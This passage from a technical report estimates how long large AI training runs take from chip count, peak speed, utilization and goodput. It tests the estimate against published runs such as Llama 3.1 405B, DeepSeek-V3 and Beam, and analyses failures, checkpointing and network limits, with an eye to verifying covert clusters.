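| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB300s | 8-bit | 6,583 | 35–39% | 17–19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100s | 8-bit | 1,412 | 32% | 16% |
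| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200s | 16-bit | 3,298 | 29% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200s | 8-bit | 4,020 | 36% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300s | 8-bit | 4,730 | 42–47% | 21–23% |

Only DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit on GB300s exceeds 40% of the chips' specified speed, which was a reasonable assumption for dense models, and none of the 16-bit tests reaches 30%. Sparse models do less arithmetic for every byte they move, which accounts for most of the difference. Faster chips can widen the gap because they shorten the arithmetic more than everything else. On racks of 72 tightly linked GPUs, Nvidia's engineers often found that the bottleneck was the CPU, which couldn't issue instructions fast enough to keep up with the GPUs.

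A sparse model can train faster than a dense one despite a lower MFU, because it needs fewer operations. Microsoft AI's model took a sixth of the operations of Llama 3.1 405B, so at half the MFU it would still need only a third of the time on the same chips. But a large enough drop in MFU outweighs the saving. A design that saves 20% of the operations but lowers MFU from 30% to 20% takes 20% longer. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares sparse designs on 64 GPUs by dividing each one's operations by its measured MFU. Judged by operations alone, a design with 5.6 billion active parameters looked better than larger ones for much of the training, but the comparison changed once MFU was included.

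There is little public evidence on utilization. When Epoch AI studied the growth of training compute, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models. In those estimates, utilization rose slightly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but recent training runs of sparse models don't fit that trend. Developers also choose which figures to publish, and utilization in the best hour of a run doesn't reliably indicate the run's average.

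Denain and Wu assume that chips deliver 15–35% of their specified performance in the main training runs of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. This is below Epoch AI's usual assumption because the H800 has less memory and network bandwidth than the H100. For reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating text, they assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

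### A range for estimates

For a competent team with modern, well-connected chips, 20–40% of the 16-bit peak is a reasonable range for the main run. Several developers of sparse models have sustained the low end of that range, and Llama 3.1, a dense model, achieved about the high end. Nvidia's best 8-bit result with a sparse model was 42–47%, but that was a benchmark with perfectly balanced experts. On the example's 1,000 H100s, with goodput still at 90%, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 65 days at 20% and 33 days at 40%.

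Within this range, about 25% seems the best single guess for a large sparse model trained in 16-bit. That is a little below Nvidia's 16-bit benchmarks and a little above the averages from real runs. At 25%, the example run would take 52 days. The 35% assumed earlier suits a dense model better.

Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization in 8-bit, which is well above the range. It implies 990 trillion useful operations per second from each H100, about three times what Nvidia's engineers got from the same chip with DeepSeek-V3. A small dense model on 16 chips would lose less time to communication than DeepSeek-V3 does on 1,024, but for a large sparse model, 50% is better treated as an upper limit.

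## Testing the formula on runs whose details are public

Enough information is public about a few training runs to compare the formula's answer with the time the run took. This section uses OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Reflection's Beam. The formula is arithmetic, so it gives the right duration whenever its inputs are right. The comparisons test whether the published inputs are the right ones to use, and show how far off an estimate would be if someone had to guess the utilization.

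### GPT-4, from leaked figures

The public numbers for GPT-4 come from the leak described earlier. Patel and Wong (2023) gathered information from many sources for *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published by SemiAnalysis. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reposts leaked figures, lists a training run of about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP on about 25,000 A100s at 32–36% MFU.

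- Peak speed of the whole stock: 25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 = 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
- Speed on the model's own arithmetic: 2.5–2.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
- Duration: 89 to 100 days.

The leaked duration is 90 to 100 days. The formula matches this so closely that the comparison probably doesn't count as a test. The leaked duration and FLOP count imply an MFU of 32–35%, so whoever compiled the figures may well have calculated the MFU from the duration. Epoch AI's estimate also comes from the duration, so it isn't an independent check.

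The calculation has no separate goodput term. *GPT-4 Tokens* attributes part of the low utilization to "an absurd number of failures" that forced restarts from checkpoints, so the leaked MFU already seems to include lost time, which makes it closer to end-to-end utilization. Applying a goodput of 90% as well would count the failures twice and give 98 to 111 days.

### Llama 3.1 405B and the 54-day mistake

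Meta published much better data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes a run that used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,384 H100s. MFU was 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% on 16,384 with sequences of 131,072 tokens. Meta also reports spending more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, which corresponds to goodput.

- Peak speed of the whole stock: 16,384 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.62 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
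- At 41% MFU and 90% goodput: 5.98 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
- Duration: 3.8 × 10^25 / (5.98 × 10^18) ≈ 6.4 million seconds, or 74 days.

Meta's model card for the Llama 3.1 family, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. Spread over 16,384 chips, that is 1,882 hours, or 78 days. The formula's prediction is about 6% too short.

Attention could account for the whole difference. Meta's figure for C, 3.8 × 10^25, follows the rule of six, which leaves out some attention operations. But Meta's figure for U, its MFU, almost certainly includes them, since it dropped only from 41% to 38% when sequences became 16 times longer. Adding the missing operations would raise C by about 4% and the prediction to 77 days. NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for the same model uses a count of 2.17 × 10^16 operations per sequence, 9% above the rule of six, which would give 80 days.

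Even so, 78 days is only an estimate of the calendar time. Any part of the run that used only 8,192 chips would have made it longer. If a quarter of the chip-hours came from that part, for example, the run would have lasted 98 days. On the other hand, the model card gives the GPU time for "training each model", which may include some fine-tuning after the main run. In that case, the main run would have been shorter.

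Meta counted interruptions to this run during "a 54-day snapshot period of pre-training", which covered only part of the run. The 54 days is widely repeated as the length of the whole run. For example, Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that Meta spent over 54 days on pretraining.

The formula alone rules out 54 days for the whole run. In that time, 16,384 H100s at full speed would do 7.6 × 10^25 operations, so the run would have needed an end-to-end utilization of 50%. Meta's highest MFU was 43%, before accounting for stoppages. Fifty-four days on the full cluster also comes to only 21.2 million chip-hours, about two-thirds of what the model card lists.

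Notebookcheck also lists 39.3 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, but that is Meta's total for all three sizes of Llama 3.1. Using that many hours in 54 days would take about 30,000 chips. A verifier who calibrated an estimate to the 54-day figure would expect other runs to take about 70% of the time they really need.

Meta's data also show that each chip ran slower when more were added. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips but kept the batch at 16 million tokens, each copy of the model had half as many sequences to process per step. Each chip's speed fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, so twice as many chips did the work 1.86 times as fast.

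### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek (2024) trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. With 37 billion active parameters, the rule of six gives 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main run, or 54 days on the whole cluster. (That this equals the misquoted figure for Llama is a coincidence.)

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper about the hardware, reports a measured time of 19.9 seconds per training step and a throughput of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At those rates, each step processed about 63 million tokens and the full run took about 235,000 steps, which again comes to 54 days.

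The two sources probably agree so closely because they rest on the same kind of measurement. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek seems to have multiplied a steady speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up elapsed hours. In that case, the 54 days leave out all stoppages. The only elapsed time DeepSeek reports for pretraining is "less than two months". If that means at most 61 days, goodput was at least 89%. DeepSeek also never had to roll the model back to an earlier state, which would have discarded finished work.

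The MFU for this run depends heavily on how one counts attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives two values, both relative to the H800's 16-bit peak. The higher value includes comparisons between all tokens, while the lower includes only each token's comparisons with earlier ones. The rule of six gives a third value for the same chips running at the same speed.

| What the count includes | MFU | Days if combined with C from the rule of six |
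| --- | --- | --- |
| All attention comparisons | 43.7% | 43 |
| Only the comparisons with earlier tokens | 38.9% | 48 |
| No attention comparisons (rule of six) | 34.6% | 54 |

Only the last row gives the right duration, because it is the only one where C and U count the same operations. Using the published 43.7% with the usual formula for C would underestimate the run's length by 11 days. This error is larger than the one for Llama and harder to spot, because each number is correct on its own.

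Using 34.6% is circular, though, because that value comes from the run's measured speed. A fairer test uses the 32% MFU that Nvidia reached when it benchmarked the same model on H100s. With that value, the formula predicts 59 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, not counting stoppages. This is 9% too long because DeepSeek achieved a higher MFU than Nvidia, even though the H800 has slower links inside each server.

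DeepSeek managed this partly by fitting the model to the hardware. It trained in 8-bit precision and limited each token to experts on at most four servers to reduce traffic between them. It also scheduled communication to overlap with arithmetic. Chips still spent about 2 of the 19.9 seconds in each step waiting for the pipeline to fill or drain.

### Beam

Beam is the most recent of the four runs and took almost the same number of operations as DeepSeek-V3. Reflection reports 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.804 trillion tokens in its *Beam Model Technical Report*, so C is 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP. The run used 6,144 GB300s, equal to about 14,000 H100s. MFU averaged 18% and goodput was 77%.

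- Peak speed of the whole stock: 6,144 × 2.25 × 10^15 = 1.38 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
- At 18% MFU: 2.49 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
- At 77% goodput: 1.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
- Duration: 3.34 × 10^24 / (1.92 × 10^18) ≈ 1.74 million seconds, or 20.2 days.

Reflection reports 21.9 days, so the prediction of 20.2 days is 8% too short. Rounding explains some of the gap, since an average MFU of 17.5% instead of 18% would add over half a day to the prediction. The prediction does match the reported time if we exclude the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes, but that agreement is partly luck, because Reflection describes the 77% as covering the whole run, "including operational events".

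The choice of inputs matters more here than for the other models. Reflection's introduction to Beam highlights an MFU of 21% and a goodput of 92.3%, which together would give a run of 14 days. But the 21% leaves out the slow periods after restarts, and the 92.3% covers only the last fifth of the steps, after Reflection had fixed many of its problems. The peak speed also has to match the one Reflection used. Its 18% assumes a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, and combining that 18% with the 2,500 peak of some versions of the chip would give 18 days.

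Beam and DeepSeek-V3 are useful to compare because their operation counts differ by 2%. Reflection's chips had 6.8 times the combined peak speed of DeepSeek's, but the Beam run finished only 2.5 times as fast. At DeepSeek's utilization, Beam would have taken about 8 days instead of 22.

Roughly half of Beam's per-chip disadvantage arose while training was running, and interruptions caused much of the rest. Reflection used mostly 16-bit numbers, while DeepSeek trained in 8-bit. Beam also activates a smaller share of its parameters than DeepSeek-V3 (4.7% against 5.5%) and trained on faster chips, both of which tend to lower MFU. Inexperience may have contributed too, since Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, but the published figures can't separate this from the other causes.

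### How close the predictions come

The table compares the four runs. For DeepSeek-V3, the prediction uses the MFU from Nvidia's benchmark and excludes stoppages, as the reported GPU-hours seem to. The "Days from a general guess" column assumes 20–40% MFU and 90% goodput for every run, regardless of what is known about its efficiency.

| Run | Chips | MFU used | Goodput used | Predicted days | Reported days | Days from a general guess | End-to-end utilization |
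| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (leaked) | 25,000 A100s | 32–36% | Included in MFU | 89–100 | 90–100 | 89–177 | 32–35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 41% | 90% | 74 | 78, from GPU-hours | 75–151 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32% | Stoppages excluded | 59 | 54, from GPU-hours | 52–104 | 31–35% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | 77% | 20 | 21.9 | 8–16 | 13% |

With good values of U and G, the formula comes within 10% of the reported duration for all four runs. Beam is the best test because only its developer published a complete calendar duration together with both efficiency terms.

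A verifier watching a covert cluster wouldn't have those values, and the general guess is much less accurate. Three of the reported durations fall inside its range, but all near the fast end, and Beam took longer than the slow end. The single guess of 25% MFU for large sparse models is also inaccurate. It gives 83 days for DeepSeek-V3, which is far too long, and 12 days for Beam, a little over half the real figure.

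Other runs fall within this range or above it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million GPU-hours on 4,096 H200s for Apertus-70B, a dense model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That works out to a run of around 61 days. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, which implies an end-to-end utilization of about 30%. Microsoft AI's 20% MFU and 90% goodput give an end-to-end utilization of 18%.

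Higher MFU figures exist, but they come from dense models or small clusters and leave out stoppages. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates an MFU of 49% for Meta's original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Meta estimated from the model's training speed that it would take about 21 days on 2,048 A100s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, or 56% MFU. At that speed, the study's training takes about 5 days on 128 chips.

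The *Deep Ignorance* run is tiny by frontier standards, at roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, but it would fall in the range where Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires approval and monitoring. Utilization measured on frontier runs could therefore be too low an estimate for a small cluster training a simple model. *Deep Ignorance* also cites an engineering handbook that puts the achievable speed of matrix multiplication on an H100 at 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 80% of the specified peak. A whole training run would have to stay well below that speed.

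For large runs, the evidence supports an end-to-end utilization of about 13–35%. On 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 33 days at 35% utilization and 90 days at 13%. The 13% figure comes from a single run. Experienced teams have mostly achieved close to 30% or more, with Microsoft AI as an exception.

### Running the formula backwards on GPT-4.5

The hardware method described earlier solves the duration formula for C, giving C = N × P × T × U × G. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's design and data where it can, but for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the number of operations. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Both ranges run from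 the 10th to the 90th percentile.

Epoch AI used these figures to estimate the run's cost. Combined with utilization, they also give C. The table uses the lowest and highest values in the end-to-end range.

| Chips and duration | Operations at full speed | C at 13% | C at 35% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s for 165 days | 1.4 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 |

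The full spread is twelvefold. Utilization contributes a factor of 2.7, cluster size 2.5, and duration 1.8. Better satellite images would therefore not help much without some idea of how efficiently the chips worked.

GPT-4's leaked figures suggest that OpenAI had already reached utilization of about a third, which is some reason to favour the 35% column. The cluster's size and the run's length are also unlikely to both be at the bottom or both at the top of their ranges. If errors in the two are independent, the middle 80% of estimates at 35% utilization would run from about 1.3 × 10^26 to 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That would put GPT-4.5 above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but at 13% utilization it could be on either side.

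A site can also have more chips than the run uses. The Llama 3.1 405B run used at most 16,384 of the roughly 24,000 GPUs in Meta's cluster. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the others as spares or for less important work. If OpenAI left a third of the Goodyear chips out of the GPT-4.5 run, every value of C in the table would fall by a third.

### GPT-4-sized runs at the largest sites

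Using the same calculation, Lee estimated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. That is around 70 runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 itself took. Lee expected Colossus 2 to have more than double that capacity by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to pass 225 runs a month by the end of 2027. These figures all assume 16-bit arithmetic.

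The runs in this comparison happen side by side. At GPT-4's utilization of about a third, each would occupy the equivalent of 25,000 H100s for a month. OpenAI reportedly used the same number of chips for GPT-4, but each was about a third as fast. A single run using the entire Atlanta site would take more than 1/23 of a month, because utilization would fall as the same batch was divided among far more chips. At Beam's lower end-to-end utilization, Atlanta could do about nine runs a month instead of 23.

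## Failures, restarts and chips that cannot be replaced

Every chip in a run contributes to every training step, so when one fails, the others wait for its result. The stall can spread through a whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds, according to *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The remaining chips usually can't continue without the failed one. Most communication software needs a fixed list of members from the start, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a Meta paper (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). A single failure therefore forces all the chips to reconnect and reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The time this takes is the main reason goodput, the G in the duration formula, falls below 100%.

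### What happens in a restart

The operator first has to notice the failure. A crash usually produces an error message within about a minute, but a hang produces none. The standard communication software for Nvidia chips waits ten minutes by default before timing out, according to *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Deng and colleagues describe a case in which a GPU became defective and every chip stopped without an error message. After the ten-minute timeout, engineers still didn't know which machine was at fault. They reproduced the problem only by training a small model on several machines for more than six hours.

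Next, the operator replaces the faulty machine and restarts the software. At Meta, returning all the GPUs to the scheduler and requesting a new set took up to five minutes. Keeping a few standby machines ready made the replacement much faster. The chips then have to reconnect. With Meta's customised software, this took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Zhao and colleagues cite about 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs with standard software.

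Reloading can take even longer. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a South Korean cluster of 504 B200s that trained a 102-billion-parameter model. Loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average. The run also had to repeat the steps completed since the last checkpoint, which took an average of 0.98 hours per failure.

Even after training resumes, the chips may not be back at full speed. In the Beam run, the first new step came a median of 9.7 minutes after a failure, but the run took another 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. *Beam Model Technical Report* puts a typical restart at roughly an hour in all. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before regaining its speed.

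The chips train at reduced speed for most of that hour, but the run's totals suggest that the average recovery still used up the equivalent of at least an hour of full-speed training. Beam lost 5.0 of its 21.9 days (23%), including 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. The other 3.3 days went to downtime and repeated steps, an average of 47 minutes for each of the 103 recoveries. Slow running after each recovery lost the equivalent of roughly another half hour, judging by the drop in MFU from 21% to 18%.

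### How often runs fail

Dividing a run's total GPU-hours by its number of interruptions makes clusters of different sizes comparable. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. Beam had 103 recoveries, or one per 31,000 GPU-hours.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on two runs that used ByteRobust, the company's system for handling failures. A dense model had 175 incidents in three months and a sparse one had 125 in a month, both on 9,600 GPUs. The oldest run in the table, Meta's OPT-175B, restarted about every 14 hours on 992 A100s, according to Borrill.

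| Run | Chips | Hours between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Goodput or effective training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 14 | 14,000 | Not given |
| Lablup's cluster | 480 B200s in use | 56 | 27,000 | Not given |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 5.1 | 31,000 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 3.1 | 50,000 | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, sparse model | 9,600 | 5.8 | 55,000 | Up to 97% |
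| Meta's recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.6 | 83,000 | 95–97% |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 12 | 118,000 | Up to 97% |

These counts aren't strictly comparable. For example, ByteDance's include deliberate restarts to change the code, and the figure for Meta's recurring job assumes eight GPUs per server. But the eightfold range is too wide for counting differences alone to explain.

If each chip fails independently, once every *m* hours on average, then a cluster of N chips fails N times as often. The mean time between failures is

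**M = m / N**

With *m* at 50,000 hours, a failure would occur every 50 hours on 1,000 chips, every 5 hours on 10,000 and every 30 minutes on 100,000. A cluster of 10,000 would have less than a 1% chance of getting through a day without a failure. At Beam's rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 19 minutes, close to the 18 minutes that Salpekar and colleagues report for that size. Their job on 32,000 GPUs had a much lower failure rate per chip, so failures may grow faster than N in very large clusters.

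Failures aren't fully independent either, because a few bad machines cause many of them. In Lablup's 63-server cluster, three servers accounted for over half of the times a server was left out of a large training job, often because operators had deliberately removed it. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) summarises Meta's experience as "one bad node spoils the bunch". If the scheduler keeps assigning work to a defective machine, the job keeps crashing, so removing that machine can improve *m* for the whole cluster.

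### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving more often means less work to repeat after a failure, but more time spent saving. Suppose each save pauses training for a time *c*, and the chips train for a time *t* between saves. Saving then adds *c*/*t* to the run. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys *t*/2 of work on average, once every M. The extra time, as a share of training time, is

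*c*/*t* + *t*/(2M)

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to *t* to zero: −*c*/*t*² + 1/(2M) = 0. The best interval is therefore

**t = √(2 × c × M)**

At this interval the two costs are equal and add up to √(2*c*/M). A restart that takes a time R adds R/M regardless of the interval, so

**G ≈ 1 / (1 + √(2c/M) + R/M)**

The approximation is good when failures are much rarer than saves. The table uses 30-second saves, 10-minute restarts and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours.

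| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval | Extra time for saves and repeated steps | Extra time for restarts | Goodput |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 55 minutes | 1.8% | 0.3% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 17 minutes | 5.8% | 3.3% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 18% | 33% | 66% |

A somewhat wrong interval between saves wastes little time. For most of its run, Lablup's cluster saved every 134 minutes, when the formula recommends 45. Saves and repeated steps took up about 2.2% of the time, compared with about 1.3% at the recommended interval.

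Faster saving can greatly reduce the time lost to saves and repeated work. ByteDance copies each chip's state to the memory of other machines while training continues, so it can save after every step with less than 0.9% overhead. Restarts are harder to shorten. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that saves and failures took only 2.1% of the Llama run's time, with a 2.5-second save every 4 minutes. But that estimate leaves out the restart time, R, and including Epoch AI's own figure of 5 minutes per recovery would more than double the loss.

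Salpekar and colleagues found that recovering from a failure on 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, a 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. (If the 18 minutes count only training time, the share is 64%.) Their estimate rose from 44% to 80% when unaffected groups of chips could keep training during a recovery.

### Operating skill

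Reflection relaunched Beam's training run for the last fifth of its steps, after adjusting its alert thresholds and checkpoint frequency and improving its detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3% on the same hardware. Some failures had nothing to do with chips. Login credentials expired in the middle of the run and crashed it, and a bug in the communication software made the run hang when network cards failed.

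The fixes may not explain the whole increase. If the 1.7 days of other use all fell before the relaunch, goodput in that period would have been about 81% without those days, and the fixes would account for about 60% of the rise. The later period also lasted only 3.4 days, so luck could have played a part. Still, if goodput had been 92.3% throughout, Beam would have finished in about 18 days instead of 22.

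ByteDance's results are stronger evidence that skill matters. Its sparse-model run had an incident every 5.8 hours, close to Beam's 5.1, yet Wan and colleagues report effective training time of up to 97% across their two runs, with the sparse model somewhat lower. ByteRobust checks the hardware every few seconds and keeps tested machines on standby. When it can't quickly identify the faulty machine, it removes the whole group containing the suspected machine and restarts. It also delays minor code changes until the next failure, so they don't need a separate restart.

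This took a lot of software and people. Reflection had two people on call at all times, and its suppliers fixed power faults and storage problems.

### Silent errors and slow chips

Some defective chips keep running but give wrong results. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines. Some investigations took several days. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of such faults, and they needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find one of them. If nobody notices the error early, the run may have to return to a much older checkpoint, or it may finish on time with a damaged model.

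Slow chips are also common, and they hold up all the others. Lablup cites Wu and colleagues, who found slow components in 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs. Those jobs took 35% longer on average. An MFU averaged over a real run already includes this loss, but an MFU from a short benchmark may not.

### A cluster without spares or support

A covert cluster may lack spare machines, vendor support and a large staff. Without them, its stock of working chips shrinks and each recovery takes longer.

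Most interruptions don't destroy a chip. Lablup's cluster had ten GPU failures with Nvidia error codes in 55 days, and the recommended first response to each was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Permanent losses can't be calculated from interruption counts, so any yearly loss rate is an assumption. Meta traced about 59% of Llama's unexpected interruptions to GPUs. If each of these had destroyed one GPU, Meta would have lost about 10% of its GPUs a year. That is probably too high for the GPUs alone, but without spare parts, a broken power supply or network card could put a whole server of eight out of use. A pessimistic rate that allows for this is 30% a year.

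If the stock shrinks at a constant yearly rate *a*, the number of working chips after a time *x* is N₀e^(−*ax*). Integrating from the start of the run to its end at T gives the total work available, N₀(1 − e^(−*a*T))/*a*. The run needs N₀T₀, where T₀ is its duration with no losses. Setting these equal gives

**T = −ln(1 − aT₀) / a**

| Duration with no losses | At 10% a year | At 30% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
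| 37 days | 37.2 days | 37.6 days |
| 100 days | 101 days | 104 days |
| 1 year | 385 days | 434 days |
| 2 years | 814 days | 1,115 days |

Chip losses hardly affect a run of a few months, because few chips fail in that time and those that do have already done about half their share of the work. Losses matter much more for long runs. At a loss rate of 30% a year, a run that would take more than 3.3 years if no chips were lost never finishes.

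The smooth curve is optimistic, however. One copy of a large model can occupy hundreds of chips, and losing one can idle the rest until the operator finds a replacement or rearranges the work. The operator could set aside spares from the start, but those chips would do no training while in reserve. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) projects that large clusters need 5–20% extra capacity to handle GPU failures. Holding back that much of a fixed stock would lengthen a run by 5–25%. Epoch AI puts the need at under 1%, but it assumes repaired or new machines keep refilling the reserve.

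Slow recovery adds to the time lost. At Lablup's cluster, training resumed a median of 3.3 hours after a failure when staff restarted it by hand. The longest wait was 53 hours, since some failures happened at night or on weekends. Automatic retries took a median of 1.9 hours when they restored training, but only 4 of 12 series of retries succeeded. Most of the others failed because of software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix. A shortage of available servers also made some retries fail for hours.

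*L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 428 failures on a large cloud platform, in jobs that used an average of 941 chips, and found that engineers had to read through logs to diagnose 89.9% of the failures. It also cites the training of BLOOM, an open model, on 384 GPUs, where each hardware failure wiped out 1.5 hours of training and recovery took another 5 to 10 hours.

The next table compares these handicaps for a run that would otherwise take 100 days. It uses Beam's failure rate, which is equivalent to one failure every 31 hours on 1,000 chips and every 3.1 hours on 10,000. The recovery times include time spent repeating work.

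| Handicap | Extra time on 1,000 chips | Extra time on 10,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent loss of 10% a year | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Permanent loss of 30% a year | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 1 hour per failure, as for Beam | 3% | 32% |
| 4.3 hours, as for manual restarts at Lablup's cluster | 14% | 139% |
| 11.5 hours, the high end for BLOOM | 37% | 371% |

The failure rates and recovery times were measured on declared clusters with support, so applying them to a covert one is an assumption. Both rates of permanent loss are also assumptions. The covert cluster's failure rate could also rise as the hardware ages. ByteDance saw more failures late in its runs and blamed this partly on prolonged use. The largest figures for 10,000 chips are unlikely, because an operator who faced a failure every three hours would have a strong reason to automate recovery.

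On 1,000 chips, recoveries of 4.3 to 11.5 hours imply a goodput of roughly 73–88%, not counting the small amount of time spent saving checkpoints. The earlier example run of 10^24 FLOP would then take 38 to 46 days, compared with 37 days at 90% goodput. Losing chips would slow a run as much as the 4.3-hour recoveries only if the run lasted about nine months with 30% of chips lost per year, or more than two years with 10% lost per year.

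## A slow network within one site

A slow network reduces U because the chips spend longer in every training step waiting for each other's results. The added wait depends on how the developer divides the model among the chips, since some exchanges move hundreds of times more data than others.

### Which exchanges need the fastest links

When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it split each layer across the eight H100s in a server and divided the 126 layers into 16 groups, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips. The run on 16,384 chips had 128 copies, and each copy processed about 131,000 tokens per step.

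An H100 can send 450 gigabytes (GB) per second to the other chips in its server. In large clusters, each chip commonly has its own 400 Gbit/s network link, which carries 50 GB per second. In the table's slow case, the eight chips in a server share one 25 Gbit/s link, so each gets 0.39 GB per second. The table assumes two bytes per number and the simplest pipeline schedule.

| Exchange | Data each chip sends per step | At 450 GB/s | At 50 GB/s | At 0.39 GB/s |
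| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within layers | 237 GB | 0.5 seconds | 4.7 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Combining gradients | 12.6 GB | 0.03 seconds | 0.25 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Between groups of layers | 1.1 GB | Under 0.01 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

Traffic within layers is the heaviest because it occurs in all 126 layers, while results pass between groups of layers at only 15 boundaries. Both kinds of traffic grow with the number of tokens in a step, but gradient traffic doesn't.

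Traffic between experts in a sparse model can be as heavy as traffic within layers. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to experts on up to four servers in nearly every layer. Based on the message sizes in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, each chip sends up to 300 GB per step. DeepSeek's network links achieve 40 GB per second in practice, so sending that much takes nearly 8 seconds of a 19.9-second step.

### Step time and gradient exchange

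Communication lengthens a step only where it doesn't overlap with computing:

**Step time = computing time + communication that does not overlap with computing**

If computation and communication overlap perfectly, the step takes as long as the slower of the two, and if they don't overlap at all, it takes the sum of both. Real runs fall in between. Perfect overlap is an optimistic assumption for gradients, because a chip has its final gradient totals only near the end of the step.

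The amount of gradient data each chip sends per step is

**V = 2 × (D − 1)/D × W × B / M**

where D is the number of copies of the model, W the number of parameters, B the bytes per number and M the number of chips that hold one copy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, explain the first part. Suppose D chips each have their own value for one gradient and all of them need the sum. It takes at least D − 1 messages before any chip has the full sum, and then the other D − 1 chips each need a message with the result. That makes 2(D − 1) messages, or 2(D − 1)/D per chip. This is close to 2 for any large D, so adding copies barely changes what each chip sends. (Network switches that add up the numbers themselves can roughly halve it.)

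For Llama, V is 2 × 127/128 × 405 billion × 2 / 128, or 12.6 GB. This figure is for 16-bit numbers, which makes it simpler to compare with other estimates. Meta added up the gradients in 32-bit numbers, which increases the traffic by about half.

By the rule of six, a training step on a batch of 16.8 million tokens (usually rounded to 16 million) needs 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million ≈ 4.1 × 10^19 operations. At Meta's measured 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 16,384 chips spend 6.2 seconds computing each step. The whole run has about 930,000 steps, so it takes 74 days at 90% goodput, the same as before.

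| Network link per eight-chip server | Gradient exchange per step | Days with full overlap | Days with no overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,200 Gbit/s (400 per chip) | 0.25 seconds | 74 | 77 |
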